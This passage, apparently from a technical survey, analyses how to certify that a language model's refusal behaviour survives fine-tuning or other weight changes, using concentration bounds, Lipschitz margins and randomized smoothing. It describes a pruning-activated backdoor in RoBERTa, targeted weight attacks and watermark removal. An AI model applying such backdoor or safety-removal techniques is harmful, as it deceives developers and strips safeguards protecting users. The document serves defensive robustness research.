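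A developer who adds noise once, or whose hardware does so by accident, ends up with one noisy copy. Its safety could be worse than the average over all the copies that the noise might have produced. The Gaussian concentration inequality limits the difference, and *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) gives a standard statement of it. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L and noise ε of scale σ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

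f(θ + ε) ≥ average of f − Lσ√(2 log(1/δ))

The logarithm is natural, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger fall. For δ = 0.01, the square root is about 3.03.

In the two-weight model, the margin averages 5 and its Lipschitz constant is 5. With σ = 0.3, the margin falls by at most 5 × 0.3 × 3.03 = 4.55 in 99% of draws, so the model still refuses. If we add 7.6 billion idle weights with the same noise on each, the length of the update grows to about 26,000, but the guarantee stays the same because the formula doesn't contain d.

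Chen and colleagues apply the inequality to benchmark scores to argue that a single noisy copy will do about as well as the average, so there is no need to average over many. In their version, L is the Lipschitz constant of the benchmark score. But the score jumps as the weights change, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the inequality puts no limit on how far the score can fall.

One could try to repair the argument with the smoothed score, the average safety score over many noisy copies. It does have a finite Lipschitz constant, at most 1/(σ√(2π)) for any model. Substituting this for L makes σ cancel, and the permitted fall becomes

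√(log(1/δ)/π)

For δ = 0.01, the permitted fall is about 1.21. A score between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous. Accepting more risk hardly helps, since the permitted fall is still 0.86 for δ = 0.1.

The bound is more useful when the second dose of noise is smaller. If we smooth the score with σ = 0.003 and then disturb the weights with noise of scale 0.0003, a tenth as large, the smoothed score can fall by at most about 0.12. But the smoothed score is an average over noisy copies of the model, so an individual copy could still score 0.

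Some concentration results don't require smoothness. McDiarmid's inequality, which the same tutorial includes, depends instead on how much the score can change when one random number changes and the rest stay fixed. On the 520 AdvBench requests, the smallest nonzero change in S is 1/520. The inequality can therefore limit the fall to 0.1 with 99% probability only if fewer than 300 weights can affect the score, or about 1,200 using its sharpest form. In a real model, a large enough change to almost any weight could presumably alter some answer, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

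By Markov's inequality, the average score limits how many copies can score badly, with no assumption about smoothness. If copies average 0.9, their average shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is 0.1, so at most a fifth of them can fall short by 0.5 or more. The bound is weak, because using it to show that 99% of copies score above 0.9 would require an average of at least 0.999.

Direct sampling, as with the 44 harmless draws, doesn't require knowing L, so it avoids all this. Chen and colleagues also report that, in practice, one draw gave results comparable to those from several, which supports their use of a single copy better than the theorem does.

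### Why noisy copies have unsafe neighbours

Concentration can also show that a model is fragile. Suppose a model counts as unsafe if its safety score is below some chosen level, and 10% of noisy copies are unsafe at a given σ. The distance from a noisy copy to the nearest unsafe model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, however jagged the boundary between safe and unsafe models, because moving a copy by some length can't change this distance by more than that length.

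The distance therefore obeys the Gaussian concentration inequality and hardly varies from copy to copy. But it is zero for the tenth of the copies that are unsafe, so it can't usually be large. Setting L = 1 and δ = 0.1 in the inequality shows that the average distance is at most σ√(2 log 10), or 2.15σ.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives sharper bounds. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below a. *Robust in Practice* (2020), a paper on attacks against quantum machine learning, states that if a set has probability Φ(a) under standard Gaussian noise, widening it to include every point within distance t raises its probability to at least Φ(a + t). For noise of scale σ, the distance is tσ.

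If 10% of noisy copies are unsafe, the unsafe set's share is Φ(−1.28). Widening the set by 1.28σ raises its share to at least Φ(0), so at least half of all noisy copies lie within 1.28σ of an unsafe model. Widening it by 3.6σ raises the share to at least about 99%. The table gives the corresponding distances for rarer failures. Its last column assumes σ = 0.001, which gives the noise a length of 87 in a model with 7.6 billion weights.

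| Share of noisy copies that are unsafe | Half of copies are within | 99% of copies are within | Distance for half, if σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 3.61σ | 0.0013 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.65σ | 0.0023 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 5.42σ | 0.0031 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 7.08σ | 0.0048 |
| One in 10¹⁰⁰ | 21.3σ | 23.6σ | 0.021 |

In the first row, half of all copies are within a distance of 0.0013 of an unsafe model, although the noise added to them was about 68,000 times as long and left 90% of them safe. Changing a single weight of typical size, about 0.02, by a fifteenth of its value moves a model by 0.0013.

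Making failures rarer increases these distances very slowly. Half of the copies can be more than 5σ from an unsafe model only if fewer than three in ten million copies are unsafe. Showing this with 99% confidence by sampling would take 16 million draws without a failure. Even then, the copies might be closer than 5σ, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on the distance.

The limit is exact when a flat boundary separates the safe models from the unsafe ones. No other arrangement with the same share of unsafe copies keeps the typical copy further from the unsafe models. A flat boundary also shows why noise and chosen updates differ so much. A chosen update can go straight towards the boundary, while noise moves the model only about σ in that direction. Nearly all of the noise's length of σ√d runs parallel to the boundary and brings the model no closer to it. Noise is mostly harmless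 because it moves the model so little in any one direction, and for the same reason a noise test can't detect a boundary more than a few σ away.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about images, with pixels in place of weights. In its example, a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, with σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original image. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the noise has a length of about 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

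They then tested five nonlinear image classifiers. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies and searched around each copy for the nearest error. The median distances were close to the isoperimetric limit. With noise of length 31.4 added to a picture of a panda, a classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies for a poodle. A deliberate search found an error at a distance of 0.189, closer than the 0.246 expected from a flat boundary.

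*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports a similar pattern for networks that classify points on high-dimensional spheres. For any such network, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. The three trained networks in the paper came close to this limit.

The isoperimetric inequality applies unchanged to weights, because it holds for Gaussian noise and arbitrary sets, but the measurements on images may not hold for weights. The boundary between safe and unsafe language models might be far from flat, and then the typical noisy copy would be even closer to an unsafe model than the table indicates.

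How much that closeness matters depends on the level below which a model's score counts as unsafe. If the level is 0.95, the nearest unsafe model may score 0.949, which is little cause for concern. If the level is 0.1, the nearest unsafe model complies with most harmful requests. The inequality holds at both levels, but the share of unsafe copies will usually be much smaller at 0.1.

The result also applies to typical noisy copies, not to the original model. Suppose every model within a distance of 87 of the original were safe and every model beyond it unsafe. Noise with σ = 0.001 would then make almost every copy unsafe, but reaching an unsafe model from the original would still take a step about as long as the noise. Concentration of measure can't rule this out, but there is experimental evidence against it. Chen and colleagues started from the original weights of real language models and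 found directions in which a much shorter step made the model unsafe.

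## Lipschitz and margin bounds on weight changes

A proof that covers the directions noise tests miss has to bound the effect of the worst weight update of a given length. The certificate for the two-weight toy model did this by dividing a margin of 5 by a Lipschitz constant of 5. The same argument works for any network whose outputs have a known Lipschitz constant in the weights, but it is hard to find a constant that is both provable and small enough to be useful.

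### The shortest update that could change an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a deterministic model picks the token with the highest score. The margin m is the difference between the highest score and the second-highest.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that any update that changes the choice must satisfy

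‖Δ‖ ≥ m/(√2 L)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, not of the margin alone, so an update of length ‖Δ‖ moves the list by at most L‖Δ‖. The margin shrinks most when this movement is split equally between lowering the chosen token's score and raising its rival's. Each score then changes by up to L‖Δ‖/√2, so the margin shrinks by up to √2 L‖Δ‖, which is where the √2 comes from.

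In the toy model, the scores are three times the first weight and four times the second, so L for the list of scores is 4. The theorem gives a certified radius of 5/(4√2), or 0.88. The true radius is 1, so the general bound is 12% too low.

L is easy to find for the last layer of a network. This layer multiplies a weight matrix by an input vector z to produce the scores, so changing the matrix by a given length changes the scores by at most ‖z‖ times that length. If the margin is 4 and ‖z‖ is 50, an update to this layer needs a length of at least 4/(50√2), or about 0.057, to change the choice.

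The bound is exact for this layer, because an update of this length can give the two tokens equal scores. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and moving a row by 2/50 = 0.04 along the direction of z changes that token's score by 2. Lowering the chosen token's score by 2 and raising the rival's by 2 closes the gap, and the two row changes have a combined length of 0.057.

Random noise again has far less effect than a worst-case weight change of the same size. If z has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, noise with σ = 0.001 on this layer has a norm 400 times the certified radius, yet it typically changes the logit gap between two given tokens by 0.07.

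### An exact formula for one layer

The Lipschitz bound gives a length below which no update can succeed, but it doesn't produce an update that succeeds. For changes to a single layer, Evans and Tanner derive the shortest update that produces a chosen new output, in three steps:

1. Choose the new scores, for example with the top token's score lowered and its rival's raised until they swap places.
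2. Work backwards through the later layers to find what the layer in question would have to output to produce those scores. Call the required change in its output D.
3. Find the smallest change to the layer's weight matrix that turns its existing input Z into that new output.

The answer to the last step is

ΔW = D Z⁺

where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. For a single input vector z, the length of ΔW comes to ‖D‖/‖z‖. In the last-layer example, D lowers one score by 2 and raises another by 2, so its length is 2.83. Dividing by 50 gives 0.057 again.

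For earlier layers, the two results agree only when the required change lies along the direction that the later layers amplify most. Otherwise they differ, because the Lipschitz bound uses the largest amplification the later layers can give any change, whereas the formula uses the amplification they give the required change.

The formula also shows that the shortest change has low rank. For one input it is the product of a column and a row, which is a matrix of rank one. If the update has to change the output for ten inputs and preserve it for all the others, D has nonzero columns only for those ten, so ΔW has rank at most ten. Preserving the other outputs can make the update longer but doesn't raise that limit. A LoRA correction of rank 16 has room for such a change, so a low rank offers little protection against an update that targets a few answers. (In a language model, each token position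 would count as a separate input, so rewriting a long answer could take a higher rank.)

The second step requires that the later layers can be run backwards, at least near the current output. Some activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions that a network applies between layers) allow this, but pooling operations, which replace a group of numbers with their maximum or average, do not. There is also no closed formula for updates that change several layers at once. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing more layers to change never increases the minimum length required. The length of the shortest single-layer update is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest update overall, and the Lipschitz bound is a lower limit.

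### How close the two results are in trained networks

Evans and Tanner first checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. They trained one layer at a time to misclassify a point while penalising long updates. With a mild penalty, every layer produced a misclassification, using updates 1.3 to 3.9 times as long as the formula's minimum. With a stronger penalty, only the last two layers did, using updates of length 0.110 and 0.112, compared with minimums of 0.104 and 0.105. No successful update was shorter than the formula's minimum, but the formula gives the shortest update for only one particular set of new scores. In the earlier layers, a different set might produce the same mistake with a shorter update.

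They then compared retrained updates with the Lipschitz bound in a ten-layer network. The bound rose and fell from layer to layer much as the updates did, and it was closer to them than one might expect from a worst-case argument. But this network had no activation functions, so it was linear, and its later layers could be multiplied into a single matrix. Measuring how much that matrix amplifies its input avoids most of the looseness in the bound that builds up across layers in a network with activation functions.

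Their main application is a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model) that stays dormant until somebody compresses the weights. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to answer reading-comprehension questions and built such a backdoor into it. Before compression, a trigger word produced the attacker's answer 1% of the time, so a developer who tested only the uncompressed model would have missed the backdoor. Pruning the model by setting the smallest 5% of its weights to zero raised the rate to 99.7%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 76.3%. Compression is often harmless, but here the attacker had trained the model so that pruning would change the weights in a harmful direction.

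One example uses the bound to estimate how much pruning is safe for a backdoored ResNet18 image classifier. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated L was about 564, which gives a radius of 0.0032. Removing 10% of the weights was an update of length 0.0020, inside the radius. Removing 11% went outside it, but the classification didn't change until 17% were removed.

The bound seems close to the truth when measured by the share of weights removed, but it is much less close when measured by the length of the update. With 17% of the weights removed, the update was 0.0914 long, about 29 times the radius. Pruning removes the smallest weights first, so the first 10% account for very little length. The factor of 29 doesn't show that the bound is loose, because a different, much shorter update might have changed the classification.

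Evans and Tanner's 10% threshold, which they describe as provable under their assumptions, depends on an estimated value of L. They measured how steeply the scores change at the original weights, but a certificate requires a limit on that steepness at every point the update could reach. For example, if a score is the product of two weights, its steepest slope is 1.41 at (1, 1) and 2.83 at (2, 2), so a measurement at the first point would understate L for an update that reaches the second.

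Evans and Tanner compared the two results on Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, using low-rank compression, which replaces a matrix with the closest matrix of a chosen lower rank. The formula doesn't strictly apply to such a model, so they replaced the later layers with a linear approximation. On the samples they tested, the rank could fall from 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the output according to the approximate formula, and to about 2,100 according to the Lipschitz bound. Both figures rest on local estimates, and they call the approximate formula a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a certificate. Although the two ranks are close, the corresponding weight changes needn't be close in length, because this kind of compression discards the weakest components first.

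### Why provable bounds grow with depth

One can get a constant that holds everywhere by bounding each layer separately and combining the results. The usual measure for a layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. A change in one layer reaches the output through all the later layers, each of which may lengthen it by a factor of up to that layer's spectral norm.

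Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, turn this into a lemma. It covers networks that alternate weight matrices with ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the network have K layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, let Uᵢ be the change to layer i, and let B be the largest norm an input can have. The output then moves by at most

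e × B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_K‖) × (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_K‖/‖W_K‖)

where every norm of a matrix is its spectral norm and e is 2.718. The lemma requires that no layer changes by more than 1/K of its own norm. The factor e allows for the changed layers amplifying each other's changes, because (1 + 1/K)^K never exceeds e.

Suppose a network has 32 layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, and each layer changes by 0.01%. The product of the norms is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and the relative changes add up to 0.0032. For an input of norm 1, the bound on the output change is the product of these two numbers and e, or about 37 million, which is far too loose to certify a margin of 4. To certify that margin, each layer could change by no more than about eight parts in a trillion, far less than the rounding error in the 16-bit numbers in which developers usually store weights.

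The result depends heavily on the spectral norms. If they were all 1, the same relative changes could move the output by at most 0.0087, and if they were all 1.1, by at most 0.18. The bound also assumes that each layer's input points exactly in the direction that the layer stretches most. There is no particular reason to expect this alignment in a trained network, so the true change is probably much smaller, but the lemma doesn't prove that.

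Neyshabur and colleagues used the lemma for another purpose, to predict how well a network performs on data it hasn't seen. The same product of spectral norms still appears in recent work of that kind, such as the error bound for image classifiers in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

### Earlier certificates for small networks

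A proof can give a tighter bound than the product of norms by following one particular input through the network. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, certified that every weight in a layer could change by up to ε without altering the classification of a given image. They enclosed each unit's activation function between two straight lines, carried those bounds through to the output, and computed the worst case exactly for the simplified network. They then searched for the largest ε at which the correct class still had the highest score.

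They tested this on a ten-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, and compared the certified weight changes with those made by an attack on its last four layers. The attack changed the weights so that the network misclassified chosen images but classified the other images as before.

| Layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
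| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

The attack's largest change was about nine times as large as the certified one in the last layer and 21,000 times as large three layers earlier. Weng and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline in the certified values: the straight-line approximation becomes looser over more layers, and earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack's changes shrank by less than half while the certified ones shrank about 4,000-fold, so the looser approximation probably explains most of the decline. But the attack didn't search for the smallest possible change, so the comparison can't settle the question.

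Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a direct formula for how far the margin can fall when every weight in one, several or all layers changes by up to ε. In the last layer, the fall is at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. For earlier layers, the formula multiplies by a norm for each later layer, so it too grows quickly with depth.

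The last-layer case agrees with Evans and Tanner's. If the 4,096 entries of z are equal and ‖z‖ is 50, their absolute values add up to 3,200, and a margin of 4 survives until ε reaches 4/6,400, or 0.000625. Changing all 8,192 weights in the two tokens' rows by that amount gives an update of length 0.057. When the entries of z are unequal, the limit on each weight and the limit on length allow different sets of updates.

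Tsai and colleagues also added their bound and a penalty on large norms to the training objective of a four-layer digit classifier. The network then kept more of its accuracy when an attacker altered its weights. They point out that such training works only for small weight changes, because the error grows so fast from layer to layer.

### What a transformer would need

Modern language models are transformers, which differ from these networks in ways that matter for the proof. Standard attention layers set how much each token draws on the others by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. They therefore become more sensitive as the input's magnitude grows, and have no global Lipschitz bound. Normalisation layers divide a signal by its own size, so a tiny change to a signal close to zero can completely alter the result.

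Neither fact rules out a certificate, because the prompts in a safety test are fixed and the proof only has to cover weights near θ. But the proof would need an upper bound on the size of the inputs to attention and a lower bound on the size of the inputs to normalisation, and both would have to hold for all of those weights.

Another approach is to train a transformer whose Lipschitz constant is bounded by design. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers, rescaled attention, and limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. They also changed the residual connections, which normally add each block's output to its input, to take a weighted average of the two instead. If a block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 32 such sums in a row can reach the same 2³² as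 before. The weighted average keeps the constant at 1 as long as each block's is 1.

Their constants measure sensitivity to the input rather than the weights, but the two are linked because changing an early layer's weights changes the input to later layers. The effect on the output depends on how sensitive those layers are to their input.

A model with two million weights, trained on Shakespeare, did well with a Lipschitz constant below 2. Constraining the constant reduced accuracy much more in a model with 145 million weights trained on ordinary internet text. With a constant of at most 10, that model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained version. To match the unconstrained version, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the limits on the weight matrices until the bound on the constant reached 10²⁶⁴, and train on four times as much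 text.

The Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for a certificate, but it reflects the method of calculation at least as much as the model. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the constrained model's largest activation was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, so researchers use upper bounds. Newhouse and colleagues think a different architecture, or an alternative to a single global bound, could improve on theirs.

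A small Lipschitz constant L also doesn't guarantee a large certified radius. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten divides both L and every margin by ten, so the radius doesn't change. To enlarge it, training has to raise the ratio of margin to L. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the weights removes the need to bound the original model's L, because the smoothed score has a known Lipschitz constant whatever the architecture.

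### Refusals many tokens long

A classifier makes one choice per input, whereas a refusal can run to dozens of tokens. Proving that a model will repeat its refusal word for word therefore requires a margin at every token, and the smallest ratio of margin to L sets the radius for the whole answer. Suppose only the last layer changes, ‖z‖ is always 50, and a refusal has twenty tokens, nineteen with a margin of 4 and one with a margin of 0.1. The certified radius is then 0.0014, one fortieth of what it would be if all twenty tokens had a margin of 4.

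The token with the smallest margin may have no bearing on safety. If a model scores "I can't" and "I cannot" almost equally, the margin is small, and a slight update could switch the wording. The certificate would fail even though the model still refused. A better proof would compare the best continuation that refuses with the best one that complies, but it would need a precise definition of refusal that covers every wording. If the model samples its answers, margins aren't enough even for a fixed wording, and the proof has to bound probabilities.

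Extending the bounds from single prompts to the safety score S is comparatively simple. Suppose the original model handles all 520 AdvBench requests safely and each request has its own certified radius. An update shorter than the 27th-smallest radius can cause at most 26 failures, which keeps S at 0.95 or above. Some methods for making safety harder to disturb instead assume a Lipschitz constant for the unsafe rate itself, even though a rate based on counts is discontinuous.

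### When rescaling changes the radius

Two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing those in the next layer by the same number leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel.

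A simple model multiplies its input by a weight a, applies a ReLU, multiplies the result by a second weight b, and refuses as long as the output is positive. With a = b = 1 and an input of 1, the output is 1, and the shortest update that stops the model refusing has length 1. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the model's outputs are unchanged, but an update of length 0.01 can bring b to zero and stop the refusal, so no correct certificate can give the rescaled model a radius above 0.01.

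Transformers have this symmetry too. Attention passes content through one matrix and then another with no activation function between them, so multiplying the first by 100 and dividing the second by 100 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

A certificate for one published set of weights still holds, because the rescaled copy is a different starting point. But the radius can't be used to compare models, because two models that behave identically can have very different radii. The lengths of fine-tuning updates don't carry over from one copy to the other either. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling changes the slopes of the training objective in inverse proportion to the weights. In the example, b becomes a hundred times smaller, and the first step of plain gradient descent moves it a hundred times as far as before.

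One remedy is to measure each layer's change relative to that layer's size, as Peng and colleagues did when they scaled their noise. Neyshabur and colleagues' lemma also uses relative changes, and rescaling affects neither these nor the product of the norms. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes the same symmetry for any number of layers, with scaling factors that multiply to one, and constructs a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't affect. It adds that measures unaffected by rescaling can still differ in how well they predict performance on new data.

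Applying a relative bound to a fine-tuned model requires the spectral norm of each layer's update. The Euclidean length of the whole update, such as the 3.14 that Chen and colleagues measured for a run on Alpaca, gives only an upper limit on each of these norms.

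## Certificates from averaging over noisy copies of the weights

Lipschitz bounds for deep networks are loose because they follow a change through every layer and assume the worst case at each one. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to the weights many times and averages the results. It derives a guarantee for the average from the noise distribution, without analysing the layers. The guarantee covers every weight update up to a certain length, but that length is short, and the guarantee applies to the average over noisy copies rather than the original model.

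### A defence for image classifiers

The standard form of the theorem comes from work on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one, which classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common answer. If 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph are classified as "panda", the smoothed classifier will still answer "panda" after any change to the pixels with a Euclidean length below 1.28σ.

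Nobody can calculate that 90% exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit on its share. They calculate the radius from that limit. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certifying one image took 110 seconds.

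With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was provably correct on 49% of the ImageNet test images under any change within a radius of 0.5, which is enough to change one pixel by half its range. With σ = 1, it could certify a radius of 3, but only for 12% of the images, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%. More noise gives a larger radius for a given share of correct copies, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

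The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls smoothing the most scalable certification method. The paper also extends smoothing to models that write free text. A classifier sorts their answers into categories, much as a judge sorts answers into safe and unsafe for the safety score.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) objects to using Gaussian smoothing on language inputs because text consists of separate tokens, and you can't add a small random number to a word. This objection doesn't apply to weights, which are numbers.

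### The proof in outline

Let p(θ) be the smoothed score, the average of S(θ + ε) over Gaussian noise ε of scale σ. For every update Δ,

p(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

Φ(a) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below a, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The proof looks for the worst arrangement of safe and unsafe models that fits the measured score:

1. Before the update, the noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud centred on θ. After it, they form a cloud of the same shape centred on θ + Δ. The clouds overlap, so the scores in one limit the scores in the other.
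2. Imagine an adversary who can decide which models in weight space are safe. The only condition is that the average score over the old cloud is p. The adversary wants the average over the new cloud to be as low as possible.
3. The adversary does best by placing the safe models where the new cloud is thinnest compared with the old one. For two Gaussian clouds, that comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of Δ. The safe models therefore fill everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to Δ, and every model beyond the boundary is unsafe.
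4. To give the old cloud an average of p, the boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of θ. The update moves the centre of the cloud ‖Δ‖ closer to it. The share of the new cloud that remains behind the boundary is the right-hand side of the formula.

A real model can't do worse than the adversary's arrangement, so the bound holds. Step 3 uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The same argument works when individual models have scores between 0 and 1.

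The proof assumes only that S stays between 0 and 1. S can jump abruptly, but its average over noisy copies of the weights changes gradually as the weights change, so the theorem needs no Lipschitz constant for the network. The smoothed score does have a Lipschitz constant, at most 1/(σ√(2π)), but using it alone gives a weaker result. Under that bound, a smoothed score of 0.9 could fall to 0.5 after an update of length 1.00σ, while the formula guarantees that this takes at least 1.28σ.

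In the toy model with two weights, the boundary between refusing and complying is a straight line at a distance of 1 from the trained weights. With σ = 0.3, 99.957% of the noisy copies refuse. The certified radius is therefore 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.99957) = 0.3 × 3.33 = 1, which equals the true distance to the boundary. Adding billions of idle weights would not change the share of copies that refuse or the certified radius.

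The toy model also shows why the theorem can't be improved on its own terms. Its flat boundary is exactly the adversary's arrangement, and an update slightly longer than 1 in the worst-case direction does bring the smoothed score below 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove the general statement: for any update longer than the certified radius, some classifier fits the measured probabilities and fails. To certify more, a proof would have to use something else about the network besides p and σ. (The flat boundary is also the extreme case of the isoperimetric inequality, so the figure of 1.28σ appears in both results.)

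### Certified watermarks

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, added noise to the weights instead of the image to protect ownership of a model. The owner trains the network to give odd answers to a set of trigger images, such as pictures overlaid with particular text. A suspect network that gives the same odd answers is probably a stolen copy. A thief can try to remove this watermark by fine-tuning.

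Removing a watermark is the same kind of problem as removing refusals. In both cases, training has put a behaviour into the weights, the owner measures how often it appears on a fixed set of inputs, and someone else wants to train it away. A theorem about watermarks can therefore be applied to safety by replacing accuracy on the trigger images with the safety score.

Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. From the sixth epoch of training, they also trained it on the trigger images while adding noise to the weights. They raised the noise level σ to 1 in 20 steps, averaging over 100 draws of noise at each step. To certify the result, they made 10,000 noisy copies of the finished network and measured how many trigger images each copy classified as intended.

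The certificate covers the median accuracy of the noisy copies instead of the average. After any update of length up to r, the median is at least the accuracy that was at percentile Φ(−r/σ) before the update. For σ = 1 and r = 1, that is the 16th percentile. If 84% of the noisy copies gave the intended answer to at least half of the trigger images, the median copy will still do so after any update of length up to 1.

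The table shows the guaranteed trigger accuracy for watermarks made of superimposed text. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

| Data and noise scale | Radius 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 1 | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% |

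When σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 3,300, thousands of times the certified radius. The watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 89.3% to 86.0%, and raising σ to 1.2 lowered it to 84.2%. At σ = 1.5, training failed with the same settings but worked with others. The certified radii stop near 1.2σ because too many noisy copies had lost the watermark, not because too few were sampled. If every copy keeps the watermark, 10,000 copies are enough to certify about 3.3σ with 99% confidence.

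Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights further than this. In the first epoch on CIFAR-10, it moved them by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.9 at 0.001. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a thief's fine-tuning would take the weights out of the certified region within 0.03 to 0.3 of an epoch.

They nevertheless call their radii substantial, arguing that no sensible certificate could exceed 1.8. When they searched for the most damaging update of that length, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.4%, slightly below chance, which would leave the network not worth stealing. But the search shows only that some updates of length 1.8 ruin the network. A thief who fine-tunes on good data moves the weights further, in a direction that presumably keeps the network useful, so an owner would want a certificate that covers updates longer than 1.8.

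The choice of norm is another limitation. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that Gaussian smoothing gives no meaningful certificate in high dimensions for norms that emphasize the largest individual changes. The most extreme of these norms limits how far any single weight may move. If all d weights move by the same amount, a Euclidean radius R allows each one to move only R/√d, which is 0.0003 for ResNet-18 with R = 1. Ren and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a mollifier, a smooth weighting function used to blur jagged functions, and derive watermark certificates for the whole family of norms.

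### A certificate for a language model

Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to the benchmark scores of language models, with fine-tuning as the update. In their safety example, the noise scale is 0.003 and the score on AdvBench is at least 0.9. Taking 0.9 as the smoothed score, the formula guarantees the following:

| Length of the update | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
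| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The certified radius for a score of 0.5 is 0.003 × 1.28, or 0.0038. Changing a single weight of typical size, about 0.02, by a fifth of its value reaches this limit. If every weight changes by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of at most 0.00000004 in each.

Rounding the weights for storage changes them by more than the certified radius. Suppose an engineer converts a model's 7.6 billion weights, each about 0.02 in size, from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so the rounding errors together make an update of length about 3. That is about 800 times the certified radius, yet developers make this change routinely and it is almost certainly harmless.

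A target of 0.5 is also less useful for safety than for image classification. An image classifier only needs the right class to win the vote, so any score above 0.5 is enough, but a smoothed safety score of 0.5 means that the noisy copies mishandle half of the harmful prompts. A developer who wants to guarantee 0.95 needs a higher starting score. If it is 0.99, the distance to 0.95 is 0.68σ, and the radius shrinks to 0.002 with the same noise.

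Bansal and colleagues made the guarantee more informative by changing what is averaged. A noisy copy counts as good if its own safety score is at least 0.95. If 90% of the copies are good before an update, then at least half are good after any update of length up to 1.28σ. The radius is still 0.0038, but the guarantee now concerns how many copies meet a specific safety standard, which makes the initial 90% harder to reach.

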